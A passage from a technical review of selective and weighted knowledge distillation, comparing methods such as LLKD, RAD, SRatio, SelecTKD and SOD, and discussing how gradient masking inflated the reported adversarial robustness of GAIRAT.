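With fixed solutions, selecting positions by entropy lost 2.1 of the 3.4 points that full distillation gained. The full-distillation runs had a standard deviation of 0.90, so the exact size of this loss is uncertain. But entropy selection also scored 0.7 points below random selection, and the standard deviations for those two methods were both close to 0.1.

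Tavor and colleagues suggest that GSM8K is too small for selection to help, and that larger datasets or more passes through the data might change the result. Selection by student entropy may also have failed to help because it misses confident errors, such as a wrong digit that the student was sure of but that can ruin a solution. Selection by KL would catch such errors, but the GSM8K experiment did not include it.

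Neither account easily explains the results of the combined selection. Choosing positions alone and choosing samples alone each lowered accuracy on fixed solutions by more than two points, but using both lowered it by only 0.7. With the student's own solutions, the combination beat full distillation by 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 1.00. Three runs are probably too few to rank methods this close together.

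### Savings in time and storage

The case for selective distillation is stronger for training a student of about the same quality in less time. Tavor and colleagues timed one run of each method on the same type of graphics card.

| Data used for distillation | Time for scoring | Total time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | none | 22h52m | 64.6 |
| Random 20% of positions | none | 18h38m | 64.1 |
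| Top 20% of texts by student entropy | 2h01m | 7h01m | 64.2 |
| Top 20% of texts by loss ratio | 8h50m | 13h36m | 64.3 |
| Top 20% of texts by KL | 9h37m | 14h42m | 64.2 |

Selecting texts by student entropy cut the total time by 69%. Selecting them by KL or the loss ratio cut it by only 36% to 41%, because scoring took much longer. These times are approximate, as another timing of ordinary full distillation came to 21h10m, more than an hour and a half shorter than the one used for comparison.

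After scoring, training takes about five hours whichever signal is used to choose the texts. Training on a random 20% of the texts should take about as long and needs no scoring, although Tavor and colleagues don't report how long it took. Student-entropy scoring therefore seems to add two hours for a gain of 0.2 points that could be chance. Most of the time saved comes from using fewer texts.

Choosing positions saves less time. An implementation that computes outputs only at the selected positions took 15h47m, versus 21h10m for full distillation in the same set of timings. It also reduced peak memory across the two models by 18%, from 33.2 to 27.1 gigabytes. Choosing positions at random could save time and memory in the same way.

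Storing teacher outputs saves the most time when a team trains more than once on the same texts. With text selection, position selection and a stored sample of the teacher's output, the first run took 8h46m and a repeat took 3h58m, and both reached 64.4 accuracy. For a corpus of 100 billion tokens, storing a sample instead of the full output reduces the space needed from about 10,000 terabytes to 19.2 terabytes, and also keeping only a fifth of the texts reduces it to 3.84 terabytes. Nearly all of the storage saving comes from storing less at each position, which doesn't depend on choosing hard examples.

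The balance would be different for a small filter with a large language model as its teacher. Calls to the teacher would likely be the main expense, and selection by disagreement requires one for every example. Selection by student uncertainty can avoid most of these calls, but so can random selection. A random sample of the same size is therefore the right comparison for both cost and accuracy.

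### Text classifiers with a noisy teacher

An earlier experiment tested selection directly on classifiers and found larger gains. In 2024, Li and colleagues distilled Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a large language model, into RoBERTa-base, a much smaller text model. Their method, LLKD, keeps examples on which the teacher is confident and the student is uncertain. The teacher saw a few examples of the task, then labelled texts from five datasets. The researchers used 500 texts with true labels for validation.

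The table shows accuracy in percent, and the student results are averages over three seeds. The last column shows how many examples LLKD trained on as a share of the number used without selection, counted over all passes through the data.

| Dataset | Teacher | No selection | Random subset | LLKD | Share used by LLKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed-RCT-20k (role of a sentence in a medical abstract) | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.4 | 73.5 | 3.7% |
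| Yahoo! Answers (topic) | 65.5 | 65.4 | 65.9 | 66.8 | 33.8% |
| Emotions (emotion in a tweet) | 59.3 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 67.0 | 24.2% |
| Arxiv-10 (field of a research paper) | 56.0 | 60.6 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 33.6% |
| BiosBias (occupation in a biography) | 75.8 | 76.0 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 10.2% |

LLKD beat the random subset on all five datasets, by an average of 2.0 points. The standard deviations for the random subset ranged from 0.3 to 1.6, so the 3.1-point gain on PubMed is fairly clear, while those on Emotions and Arxiv-10 are less certain. Macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally, rose by an average of 2.5 points over the random subset. On BiosBias, which has 28 occupations, macro-F1 rose by 3.5 points and accuracy by 0.8, which suggests that LLKD helped more with rare classes.

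Neither signal achieved this alone. Picking the examples with the highest student uncertainty beat the random subset by an average of 0.5 points, and so did picking those with the lowest teacher entropy. Li and colleagues also removed each threshold from LLKD in turn, and accuracy fell every time. On PubMed, however, removing the teacher threshold raised the share of data used from 3.7% to 13.3%, and removing the student threshold raised it to 67.8%. These tests therefore changed the amount of data as well as the signal.

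The main comparison has the same problem, because Li and colleagues describe the control as a random subset of each batch but do not give its size. This matters most on PubMed, where the random subset beat training on all the data by 1.4 points. Training less on noisy labels may have helped by itself, perhaps because the student had less opportunity to memorise the teacher's mistakes. Without a random 3.7% subset for comparison, we can't tell how much of LLKD's 3.1-point lead came from choosing the right examples.

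Label noise also helps explain why LLKD gained more than the methods in Tavor's experiment. LLKD's student trained only on the teacher's top label, which doesn't show how confident the teacher was, and the teacher was wrong on 24% to 44% of the test examples. Filtering out low-confidence answers therefore removes many errors that the student would otherwise learn. Such filtering helps less with soft labels because they already include the teacher's uncertainty.

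A test with a more accurate teacher fits this explanation, since such a teacher makes fewer errors for a confidence threshold to remove. On Arxiv-10, Li and colleagues replaced Llama with Gemma, another language model, which raised the teacher's accuracy from 56.0% to 59.5%. LLKD's lead over the random subset fell from 2.6 points to 1.3. However, the test covers only one dataset, and both leads are within the variation between runs.

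Li and colleagues also tried adding continuous weights to selection, which raised accuracy by an average of 0.1 points. Nearly all of that gain came from PubMed, where accuracy rose by 0.6 points with a standard deviation of 0.94. Accuracy barely changed on three datasets and fell by 0.2 points on BiosBias. They conclude that weighting generally improves the results, but almost all the benefit of the combined method came from selecting which examples to keep.

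### Selection combined with a new loss

He et al. report a larger advantage for language models with DA-KD, which repeatedly adjusts the training set according to each sample's difficulty. They say it outperforms the best earlier distillation methods by 2% at half the training cost, and that one student surpassed a teacher 4.7 times its size.

DA-KD also uses a new loss function, because He and colleagues found that optimisation with existing distillation losses becomes unstable when most of the training samples are difficult. The 2% figure is for both changes together. It also comes from comparing DA-KD with other distillation methods rather than with training on a random subset of the same size, so it cannot show how much the choice of samples contributed.

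Tavor and colleagues tested DA-KD's difficulty score, the loss ratio, without DA-KD's new loss. Selecting positions by this score gained 0.2 points over full distillation and 0.4 over selecting positions at random. Selecting whole texts by the score gave an accuracy of 64.3 in a single run, compared with an average of 64.0 for random texts. This does not fully test DA-KD's selection rule, because Tavor and colleagues scored the texts once and kept the hardest fifth, while DA-KD updates its selection and samples from several levels of difficulty to keep the data varied.

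## When does a hard example mislead the student?

A student can disagree strongly with its teacher because it has not yet learned the example, because it is too small to learn it, or because the teacher is wrong. Extra weight is the right response only in the first case. If the student is too small, extra weight in one region can lower its accuracy elsewhere, as in the interval example. If the teacher is wrong, as on message E, extra weight makes the student learn the mistake faster.

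The disagreement score can be the same in all three cases. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) warns that different failures can look alike in the distillation loss but need different remedies, such as a better teacher, a larger student or a different training target.

### When the teacher is wrong

Boosting, an older method that builds one classifier from a sequence of simple ones, is known to handle mislabeled examples poorly. In AdaBoost, the standard version, each round raises the weight of the examples that the latest classifier got wrong. If that classifier has a weighted error of 30%, the weight of its errors grows by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, relative to the examples it got right. A mislabeled example counts as an error whenever a classifier answers it correctly. After ten such rounds, it has about 4,800 times the weight of an example that every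 classifier got right. Disagreement weights don't compound like this, but they also rise when the student is right and its training target is wrong.

In distillation, wrong targets are especially common among the examples that uncertainty weighting favours. In *Robust Active Distillation*, Baykal, Trinh and colleagues (2023) compared a teacher with 60.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 to a student with 49.4%. The teacher was wrong most often on the images where the student's margin was smallest. The student did much better when trained only on small-margin images the teacher had labelled correctly than when the training set also included mislabelled ones. With unlabelled data, nobody knows which of the teacher's labels are wrong, so their method, RAD, uses only an estimate of how many are.

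RAD gives each example a gain g, which is 1 minus the gap between the student's two largest probabilities. Suppose the teacher mislabels m of n examples. A correctly labelled example earns g, and a mislabelled one costs (1 − m/n)g. RAD chooses sampling probabilities that give the highest expected total if the m errors fall in the worst possible places. The solution keeps the k examples with the largest gains and draws each with probability proportional to 1/g, where k maximises

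(k − (2 − m/n)m) / Σⱼ (1/gⱼ)

and the sum runs over the k examples. Each example's probability times its gain is then the same, so an error does equal damage wherever it falls.

For the five messages, the teacher is wrong only on E, so m = 1. RAD keeps B, D and E, and draws D 29% of the time and B and E 36% of the time each. Ordinary uncertainty sampling would pick D first, since the student is completely undecided about it. RAD draws E as often as B because the student is equally uncertain about both. It therefore reduces the risk from teacher errors but can't identify them.

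In tests on four image datasets, RAD consistently produced more accurate students than random selection, selection by student entropy and several other methods. It kept its advantage on photographs of house numbers, where the teacher's accuracy was as high as 92%. RAD also chooses examples before the teacher labels them, which reduces the number of teacher calls. The money saved may be less than Baykal and colleagues suggest, because they miscalculate the cost of labelling a million 100-token texts as $6 million. At their price of 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, the cost is $6,000.

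Iliopoulos, Kontonis and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples*, use a small labelled set to estimate where the teacher's errors distort the loss. Let e be the probability that the teacher is wrong about an example. Let D, the distortion, be the student's loss on the wrong label divided by its loss on the true one. The expected loss on the teacher's label is

(1 − e)ℓ_true + eℓ_wrong = ℓ_true × (1 + e(D − 1))

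so the weight that restores the true loss is

w = 1/(1 + e(D − 1))

Suppose the teacher mislabels 20% of the messages of some type, and the student gives the true class a probability of 0.8. The student's loss is 0.22 on the true label and 1.61 on the wrong one, so their ratio D is 7.2 and the weight is 0.45. If the student is undecided, the two losses are equal and the weight is 1. The formula gives less weight to examples where the student is already confident and right, because a wrong label would add most to the loss there.

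The values of e and D are unknown for an unlabelled example, so Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate them from labelled examples on which the teacher and student are about as confident as they are on the unlabelled one. They usually measure confidence by the gap between a model's two largest probabilities. With 2,000 labelled examples, they average over the 22 nearest. They also cap the weight at 1, because the formula can exceed 1 when both models give the same wrong answer, and the extra weight would reinforce that answer.

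These two confidence measures don't capture whether the models agree. On message C, the teacher's score is 0.95 and the student's is 0.05, so both gaps are 0.90. A message that both models score 0.95 has the same gaps, so it gets the same weight.

The correction also applies to the size of the loss, not the direction of training. If the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, training on its labels moves the student's probability for the true class toward 0.8, and a constant weight of 0.45 only slows that movement. The proofs cover weights that change with the student's parameters, but in the main experiments Iliopoulos and colleagues computed the weights once and held them fixed. In practice, the method probably helps mainly by giving doubtful labels less influence and reliable ones more.

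Weighting gave small but consistent gains of 0.4 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, 0.1 to 0.6 on CIFAR-100 and about 0.2 on ImageNet. Updating the weights after every epoch usually helped more. With those updates, the method beat weighting based only on the teacher's uncertainty by 1.0 to 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, but the two were about equal on CIFAR-100.

The labelled images used to estimate weights might be more useful for improving the teacher. With 7,500 labelled training images from CIFAR-10, estimating weights from 2,000 further labelled images raised the student's accuracy from 68.3% to 69.0%. Adding 2,500 labelled images to the training set instead, without any weighting, raised it to 72.5%. The difference was much smaller with 15,000 training labels, where weighting added 0.8 points and the extra training images added 1.1.

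If an example has a true label, engineers can correct its target without changing its weight. Biehler and colleagues describe a method called Probability Shift. When the teacher is wrong, the method swaps the probabilities that the teacher assigned to the true class and the predicted class. Message E's target would change from 0.05 to 0.95. This works only if the true labels are more reliable than the teacher.

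### When the student is too small

In *Medium-Difficulty Samples Constitute Smoothed Decision Boundary for Knowledge Distillation on Pruned Datasets* (2025), Chen, Xu and colleagues tested whether a small student should train on the hardest examples. They ranked the CIFAR-100 training images by the teacher's loss on the true label, then kept only the hardest, the easiest or the middle ones. The table shows the student's accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

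| Images kept | 40% of the data | 70% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.0 | 63.9 |
| Hardest | 54.2 | 65.0 |
| Easiest | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| Medium | 57.6 | 65.6 |
| Medium, with adjusted teacher logits | 58.0 | 66.2 |

With 40% of the data, the medium set leaves out the hardest 30% and the easiest 30% of the images. The student trained on the hardest images did worse than the one trained on random images, and 3.4 points worse than the one trained on the medium set. With 70% of the data, the student trained on the hardest images did better than the one trained on random images, and its gap to the medium set fell to 0.6 points. At that size, the hardest and medium sets share most of their images, because the medium set only replaces the hardest 15% of the dataset with easier images.

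Chen and colleagues attribute the poor result at 40% to a shift in the student's decision boundary. A small student cannot reproduce the teacher's fine distinctions between similar images, so training on the hardest ones can push its boundary into neighbouring classes. Images of medium difficulty give a smoother boundary that the student can learn. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the accuracy results because it comes largely from plots made by reducing the network's features to two dimensions and fitting a new classifier to them, which can distort the shape of the original boundary.

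They suggest that hard images did better at 70% because the larger set gave the student more training steps. If so, the student could have learned some of the images that hurt it at 40% if it had trained for longer. The ranking also uses the teacher's loss, so the hardest images include those the teacher gets wrong. The experiment shows that keeping only hard examples can be harmful, but not whether the harm comes from the student's limited capacity or the teacher's mistakes.

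On ImageNet, a student trained on the medium-difficulty half of the data reached 69.98% accuracy in half the usual time. A random half gave 69.39%, and distillation on all the data gave 70.72%. The 0.4-point improvement in the paper's abstract is over a student trained without a teacher. With 70% of the data, the medium-difficulty set reached 70.92%, slightly above full distillation. But these runs also rescaled the teacher's logits for each kept image to match the average spread for its class, and the full-data run did not. Rescaling added about half a point on CIFAR-100, so it could account for the 0.2-point lead.

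Ranking by the teacher's loss alone does not show whether the student needs help with an example. Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and Luss (2019), in *Enhancing Simple Models by Exploiting What They Already Know*, look for examples that are easy for the teacher and hard for the student. Their method, SRatio, trains the student once with equal weights, then retrains it with weights of

w = teacher's probability for the true class / student's probability for the true class

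If w exceeds a cap, SRatio sets it to zero, whereas the training loop described earlier would only reduce it to the cap. Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that a very large ratio usually marks an example that is too hard for the student, and that trying to fit it would make the student worse on other examples. The ratio's numerator can be an average over partial versions of the teacher, such as the first 10, 20 and 30 trees in a large group of decision trees.

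Message B has a ratio of 1.75, A and D are close to 1, and E is only 0.08. C has a ratio of 19, so a cap of 10 would remove it. Removing C is sensible if the student is too small to learn it, but a mistake if the student only needs more training. The ratio is less erratic than DA-KD's ratio of losses. For the earlier scores of 0.999 and 0.98, SRatio's weight is 1.02, while DA-KD's is 20.

SRatio avoids the teacher's mistake on E because it uses the true label. If it used the teacher's predicted label instead, E's ratio would be 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, higher than B's.

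Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that a weighted loss of this kind, plus a constant, is an upper bound on the ordinary loss. The proof uses weights between 1 and the cap, so it does not cover cases where SRatio drops an example or gives it a weight below 1. In experiments on six small datasets and CIFAR-10, SRatio was the best method in 16 of 27 comparisons and tied for best in the rest. The students included single decision trees and linear classifiers, which are much simpler than most distilled networks, so weighting the examples should matter more for them.

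### Giving disagreement less weight

*SelecTKD* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual rule for language models by giving tokens less weight when the student's choice is implausible under the teacher model. In the simpler version, a position gets a weight of 1 if the student's most likely token is among the teacher's top five, and 0.01 otherwise.

The other version draws five tokens from the student's probabilities. It accepts each token with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the teacher and student give it. The position gets full weight if at least one token passes. Since a single draw passes with probability Σ min(p, q), the chance of full weight is

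1 − (1 − Σ min(p, q))⁵

Huang and colleagues distilled a language model with 7 billion parameters into one with 1.5 billion and used GPT-4o models to compare the smaller model's answers with those of older models. The student won 41.2% of comparisons after plain distillation and 43.3% with the second version of SelecTKD. Adding SelecTKD to DistiLLM-2, their strongest baseline, improved results by 0.7 to 0.9 points across three pairs of models.

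Ordinary disagreement weighting, with the Hellinger distance between the models as the weight, had a win rate of 41.7%, half a point more than uniform distillation and 1.6 points less than SelecTKD. Neither method rescales its weights to average 1, so differences in the effective learning rate may have affected the comparison. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that putting less weight on disagreement can work better than putting more. The penalty need not be severe, since raising the weight of rejected positions from 0.01 to 0.1 barely changed the win rate. Setting it to zero lowered the win rate by half a point.

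Huang and colleagues attribute the gains to filtering out positions where the teacher is uncertain, but their test does not measure the teacher's uncertainty directly. A teacher can assign 99% probability to one token and still rank the student's wrong choice in its top five, in which case the position gets full weight even though the models disagree strongly. Their ablations also have no control that rejects the same number of positions at random, so part of the gain might come from training on fewer positions.

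The next table applies RAD, SRatio and SelecTKD to the five messages. The SRatio column assumes a cap of 10, and SelecTKD uses five draws.

| Message | Situation | Share of RAD's draws | SRatio weight | Chance of full weight in SelecTKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both models are confident and right | 0% | 1.01 | over 99% |
| B | The student narrowly misses it | 36% | 1.75 | over 99% |
| C | The student misses it with confidence | 0% | 0 | 41% |
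| D | Both models are undecided | 29% | 1.04 | over 99% |
| E | The student is right and the teacher is wrong | 36% | 0.08 | 95% |

All three methods reduce the influence of C, the example the student gets most wrong, even though the teacher classifies it correctly. Only SRatio gives E little weight, because it is the only method that uses true labels. Reducing the influence of examples where the student and teacher disagree strongly therefore protects the student from some bad targets, but also leaves its confident mistakes uncorrected.

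The case for giving disagreements less weight is stronger when a student's early mistake changes what the teacher has to judge. In *SOD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study small language models that solve problems by writing code, running it and reading the result. They train on-policy, meaning on the student's own solutions. If the student writes faulty code, the wrong result becomes part of the text the teacher must continue, and the teacher may rarely have seen text like it. In a sample of 800 solutions, the teacher's entropy rose and became more variable in the later steps of solutions that contained errors.

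SOD measures the divergence dₖ of each step as the average size of log q − log p over the tokens the student wrote. Its formula multiplies the ratios of divergences between consecutive steps, but all the intermediate terms cancel. Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, the weight is

wₖ = min(d₁/dₖ, 1 + δ)

where δ limits how far the weight can rise above 1. If the divergence in four steps is 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.4, the weights are 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.5. Multiplying dₖ by its weight gives d₁ in every step where the limit does not apply, so SOD largely prevents steps with large divergence from dominating the loss. The weight also recovers if the student corrects its mistake.

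Zhong and colleagues compared several weighting rules on a student with 1.7 billion parameters. The scores are averages over two mathematics competitions, a science test and a coding test.

| Weights on the steps of a solution | Average score |
|---|---|
| Zero after the first coding error | 31.9 |
| Uniform | 34.7 |
| Falling by 10% per step after the first error | 37.1 |
| SOD without an upper limit | 38.1 |
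| SOD | 43.0 |

Ignoring everything after an error was worse than uniform weighting, so the teacher's later predictions must still have been useful. The upper limit on the weights accounted for almost five points of SOD's eight-point gain over uniform weighting, which suggests that stability matters as much as the choice of steps. For a smaller student with 600 million parameters, Zhong and colleagues report a 20.86% relative improvement over the next best method, from a score of 20.0 to 24.2.

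With a larger teacher, the smallest student did worse under uniform distillation but better under SOD. This fits the idea that divergence is a warning sign when the capacity gap is wide. But all the experiments used one family of models and one kind of tool. A filter that classifies separate messages has no chain of earlier mistakes to degrade its teacher's predictions, so SOD gives little reason to discount disagreements between that teacher and the student.

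### How many examples are harmful?

*When Does Knowledge Distillation Hurt?* (2026) suggests that harmful examples may be common. In a 141,000-sample summarisation dataset, it labels 48.7% of the samples it probed as helpful for distillation and 51.3% as "harmful or neutral". Because the second group includes neutral samples, this result doesn't show that half the samples damage the student.

The labels come from a gradient-alignment score. Such scores generally compare the direction in which a sample would move the student with a direction known to be useful. Samples scoring above zero count as helpful, and the rest as harmful or neutral. The two groups differ in score by definition, because the sign of the score determines the group, though the paper presents their averages of +0.162 and −0.168 as a clean separation. Random noise centred on zero would also put about half the samples on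 each side. A stronger test would compare removing the samples labelled harmful with removing the same number at random.

Common weighting signals barely predicted the score. KL divergence had a correlation of 0.066 with the score, so it explained less than half a percent of the variation, and student entropy had a correlation of 0.073. Teacher confidence did little better, and filtering samples by confidence hardly changed the quality of the summaries. Either these signals are poor guides to which samples help, or the score is too noisy for any signal to predict.

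### Telling the causes apart

The most direct way to check for teacher error is to have people label an audit set by hand, using a random sample of the messages on which the teacher and student disagree. With two classes, exactly one model is right about each of these messages. If the teacher is right on 70 of 100 audited messages, it is probably right on between 61% and 79% of all the disagreements, and following it there would correct more of the student's predictions than it would make wrong.

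The average can hide a difference between the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose the teacher is right on 45 of the 50 messages that only it flags, but on 25 of the 50 that only the student flags. Extra weight makes sense for the first group, but on the second the teacher is no better than chance.

An audit can't show whether the student is able to learn the right answer. RHO-LOSS, a selection method that Sören Mindermann and colleagues published in 2022, addresses this with a reference model that has learned from separate data. It prefers examples with a high reducible loss:

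reducible loss = student's loss on the label − reference model's loss on the same label

If the student gives the label a probability of 0.05, its loss is 3.00. If the reference gives the label 0.90, its loss is 0.11. The reducible loss is the difference, 2.89, which suggests that the student can still learn the example. If the reference also gives the label 0.05, the reducible loss is zero. The label may be wrong or the example may be too hard, and neither is a reason to give it extra weight. Baykal and colleagues cite this work for the observation that the hardest examples tend to be outliers or have noisy labels.

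When this test is used in distillation, the reference model should learn from true labels. If it learns from the teacher's labels, it can also learn the teacher's mistakes, which will then appear learnable. The reference model should also be about the same size as the student, because a larger model may easily fit an example that the student could never fit.

Engineers can also watch whether disagreement falls during training. Chen and colleagues found that late in a 240-epoch run, the student was still far less accurate than the teacher on the hardest 30% of training images, which suggests that lack of time was not the only problem. A slow fall is harder to interpret. In the earlier scam example, the student could learn a rare group perfectly but needed about 4,200 steps to reach the threshold. Disagreement also falls when the student learns the teacher's mistakes, as it would if the student's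 score for message E dropped from 0.60 to 0.05.

Engineers can settle some of these cases by briefly training the student with extra weight on the suspect group, then measuring its accuracy on audited messages it has not trained on. If accuracy rises on the group and holds elsewhere, the student probably needed more training. If accuracy rises on the group but falls elsewhere, that suggests the student is too small. If the student agrees with the teacher more often on the group but becomes less accurate, the teacher is probably wrong there.

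## Does boundary-focused distillation make the student robust to adversarial attack?

Some ways of weighting training samples make a distilled student harder to attack. The best-supported one bases each image's weight on the teacher's uncertainty about the attacked image, rather than on the student's uncertainty or its disagreement with the teacher. An earlier method gave more weight to images close to the classifier's own decision boundary, and it seemed far more robust than plain training until researchers tested it with a different attack.

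### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the standard defence, replaces each training image with an adversarial example made for the current model:

1. Add a small random change to the image.
2. Calculate how the model's loss depends on each pixel, and move every pixel one fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now further than a limit ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
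4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Train the model to give the altered image its true label.

Steps 1 to 4 are an attack called projected gradient descent, or PGD. The whole procedure looks for the model that minimises

average over images of max { loss(x + δ, y) : every pixel of δ within ±ε }

where x is the image, y its label and δ the change. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, use ten steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. A pixel with a value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can move by 2 in each step, but has to stay between 92 and 108.

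In their tests on CIFAR-10, a small network called ResNet-18 reached 84.27% accuracy on unaltered images after this training, and 40.85% under AutoAttack. TRADES, a variant from 2019, reached 82.70% and 46.46%. It trains on the true label for the unaltered image, and adds a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs before and after the attack:

CE(y, f(x)) + λ KL(f(x)‖f(x + δ))

The second term resembles distillation, except that the model's own output on the unaltered image serves as the soft label.

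Weights are more likely to matter in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, found that networks large enough to fit every ordinary training image still made many errors on adversarial ones after 100 epochs, and that much larger networks did only somewhat better. Weights can therefore affect which errors remain, as they did for the small student in the interval example.

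### Adversarial distillation

Adversarial distillation still generates attacks against the student, but takes the training target from a teacher that is already robust to attacks. The methods differ in which quantity the attack is designed to increase and which version of the image the teacher is given.

| Method | What the attack increases | Student's target on the attacked image | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
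| ARD (2020) | Student's loss on the true label | Teacher's output on the original image | Uniform |
| RSLAD (2021) | Gap between the student's output and that target | Teacher's output on the original image | Uniform |
| IAD (2021) | Student's loss on the true label | Teacher's output | Teacher's estimated reliability under attack |
| AdaAD (2023) | Gap between the models on the attacked image | Teacher's output on the attacked image | Uniform |
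| IGDM (2025) | Same as AdaAD | Same as AdaAD, plus how the teacher's output changes under attack | Uniform |

IGDM is an add-on to other methods, and the version here combines it with AdaAD.

Lee and Chung trained ResNet-18 students from 15 public teachers with each method. Averaged over the teachers, the students' accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.2% for both ARD and IAD, 47.6% for RSLAD, 49.1% for AdaAD and 49.6% for IGDM. IAD uses the same attack as ARD, so comparing the two is the closest available test of IAD's weighting, which made no difference on average. Changing the attack and the target raised robust accuracy by up to four points without any change to the weighting.

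### Weights based on error and distance

MART, a 2020 method without a teacher, gives more weight to images that the model gets wrong. Its loss is

CE(y, f(x + δ)) + (1 − p) KL(f(x)‖f(x + δ))

where p is the probability that the model gives the true class. The weight applies only to the second term, which again asks for the same output before and after the attack. An image with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and one with p = 0.3 gets 0.7.

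GAIRAT, the method of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, measures distance to the boundary. For each image it counts κ, the number of attack steps at which the model still gives the right label. An image that the model misclassifies from the start has κ = 0, and one that survives all K steps has κ = K. The count is a rough estimate of the input margin, and it costs almost nothing because the training attack runs anyway. The weight is

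w = ½ [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))]

With λ = 0 and ten steps, the weights are as follows.

| Steps survived | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00005 |

GAIRAT then divides each weight by the batch total. Like other weighting methods, it starts with a period of uniform weights.

One argument for such weights, made by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, is that adversarial training weakens the extra influence that the ordinary loss gives hard examples. The model learns specifically to avoid large losses under attack, so the size of the loss becomes a poorer sign of which images matter.

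Their other argument concerns robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls late in training while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. As training proceeds, the model classifies more training images correctly at every attack step. With uniform weights, these easy images dominate the updates, and the model learns little from the few it still gets wrong.

GAIRAT's first results looked strong. On CIFAR-10, with a much larger network than ResNet-18, it reached 53.76% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at the end of training, compared with 46.73% for plain adversarial training. Under a harder version of the attack, with five random starts of 40 steps each, it reached 50.32%, compared with 46.08%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by only about one point.

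### How a weak test attack creates an illusion

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained GAIRAT and changed one thing in the test, multiplying the model's logits by 10 while the attack computed its steps. This doesn't change the model's predictions, because the largest logit stays the largest.

| Training method | 20-step attack | Same attack, logits × 10 | Lower score |
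|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.73% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 43.89% |

An attacker can try both versions, so the lower score is the one that matters. On that score, GAIRAT goes from leading by seven points to trailing by about three. The attack with five random starts gives similar scores of 43.27% for GAIRAT and 46.08% for plain training. The size of the deficit is less certain than the reversal, because Hitaj and colleagues compared their own GAIRAT model with a public model trained by other researchers.

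A model's accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where that one fails. A training method can therefore raise the measured accuracy either by making the model harder to fool or by making the attack worse at finding errors that still exist. The second effect is called gradient masking, because the gradients that the attack follows no longer lead it to the nearest error.

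Hitaj and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's first scores to gradient masking. A ten-class example shows how this could happen. Suppose the model gives the true class a logit of 1.0, its closest rival 0.8 and the other eight classes 0. The attack raises the loss partly by raising the wrong classes' logits, in proportion to their probabilities. The rival has only 22% of the probability on wrong classes, so the attack mostly raises the other eight logits, which are far behind. When all the logits are ten times larger, the rival has 99.7%, and the attack concentrates on the boundary it can cross. GAIRAT gives almost no weight to images far from the boundary, so it does little to make the model confident about them. Flat outputs like those in the first case would be a natural result.

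Scaling has the opposite effect on a confident model. If the true class already has nearly all the probability, larger logits push the loss and its gradient toward zero, so the attack has no useful gradient to follow. This explains why plain adversarial training looked better with scaled logits. A tester therefore cannot use one scale for all models.

Running the same attack for longer may not expose the problem. GAIRAT's accuracy barely fell under 200 small steps, because each step used the same misleading loss. AutoAttack guards against this because one of its attacks uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on their model. The version of GAIRAT that scored 59% under AutoAttack was also trained on extra images. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that GAIRAT does not defend equally well against all attacks.

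The choice of attack also affects comparisons between distillation methods. In one of Lee and Chung's tests, IGDM and TRADES had similar accuracy under PGD (48.58% and 48.81%), but under AutoAttack IGDM fell to 44.76% and TRADES to 46.46%.

### Smallest margins first in dataset distillation

*Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also favours small margins, but for dataset distillation, which compresses data rather than models. It replaces a large training set with a few synthetic images, such as ten per class, so that a new network can train quickly.

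Their method, C²R, attacks each image and estimates its robust margin, which is the smallest gap the attack can produce between the true class's logit and the largest other logit:

m(x) = min over δ of [f_y(x + δ) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x + δ)]

The margin m is negative if the attack succeeds. C²R then processes the images in descending order of the score max(0, 1 − m), so those with the smallest margins come first. This changes the order of training rather than the sample weights.

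With ten synthetic images per class, the ordering alone raised average accuracy over the test attacks from 24.81% to 26.73% on CIFAR-10, and from 9.40% to 11.45% on CIFAR-100. These averages come from a much easier test than the one in adversarial distillation, with a limit of 2/255 on each pixel. At 8/255, the full method had 0.88% accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10. At 4/255, it scored 2.31% under an attack that the paper calls AutoAttack, while an earlier method scored 5.07%. (The paper cites a later adaptive attack under that name, so these scores may not be comparable with standard AutoAttack results.)

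The theoretical case for starting with the smallest margins is also weaker than it looks. C²R's derivation shows that the image with the smallest margin has the largest loss. But robust accuracy is the share of images with positive margins, so it doesn't depend on how negative the other margins are. Suppose four images have margins of −5, −0.1, 0.1 and 3, which gives a robust accuracy of 50%. Raising the first margin to −4 leaves robust accuracy at 50%, while raising the second to 0.1 increases it to 75%. A rule aimed at robust accuracy would favour images with margins near zero, and might ignore those with very negative margins.

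### Why a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student

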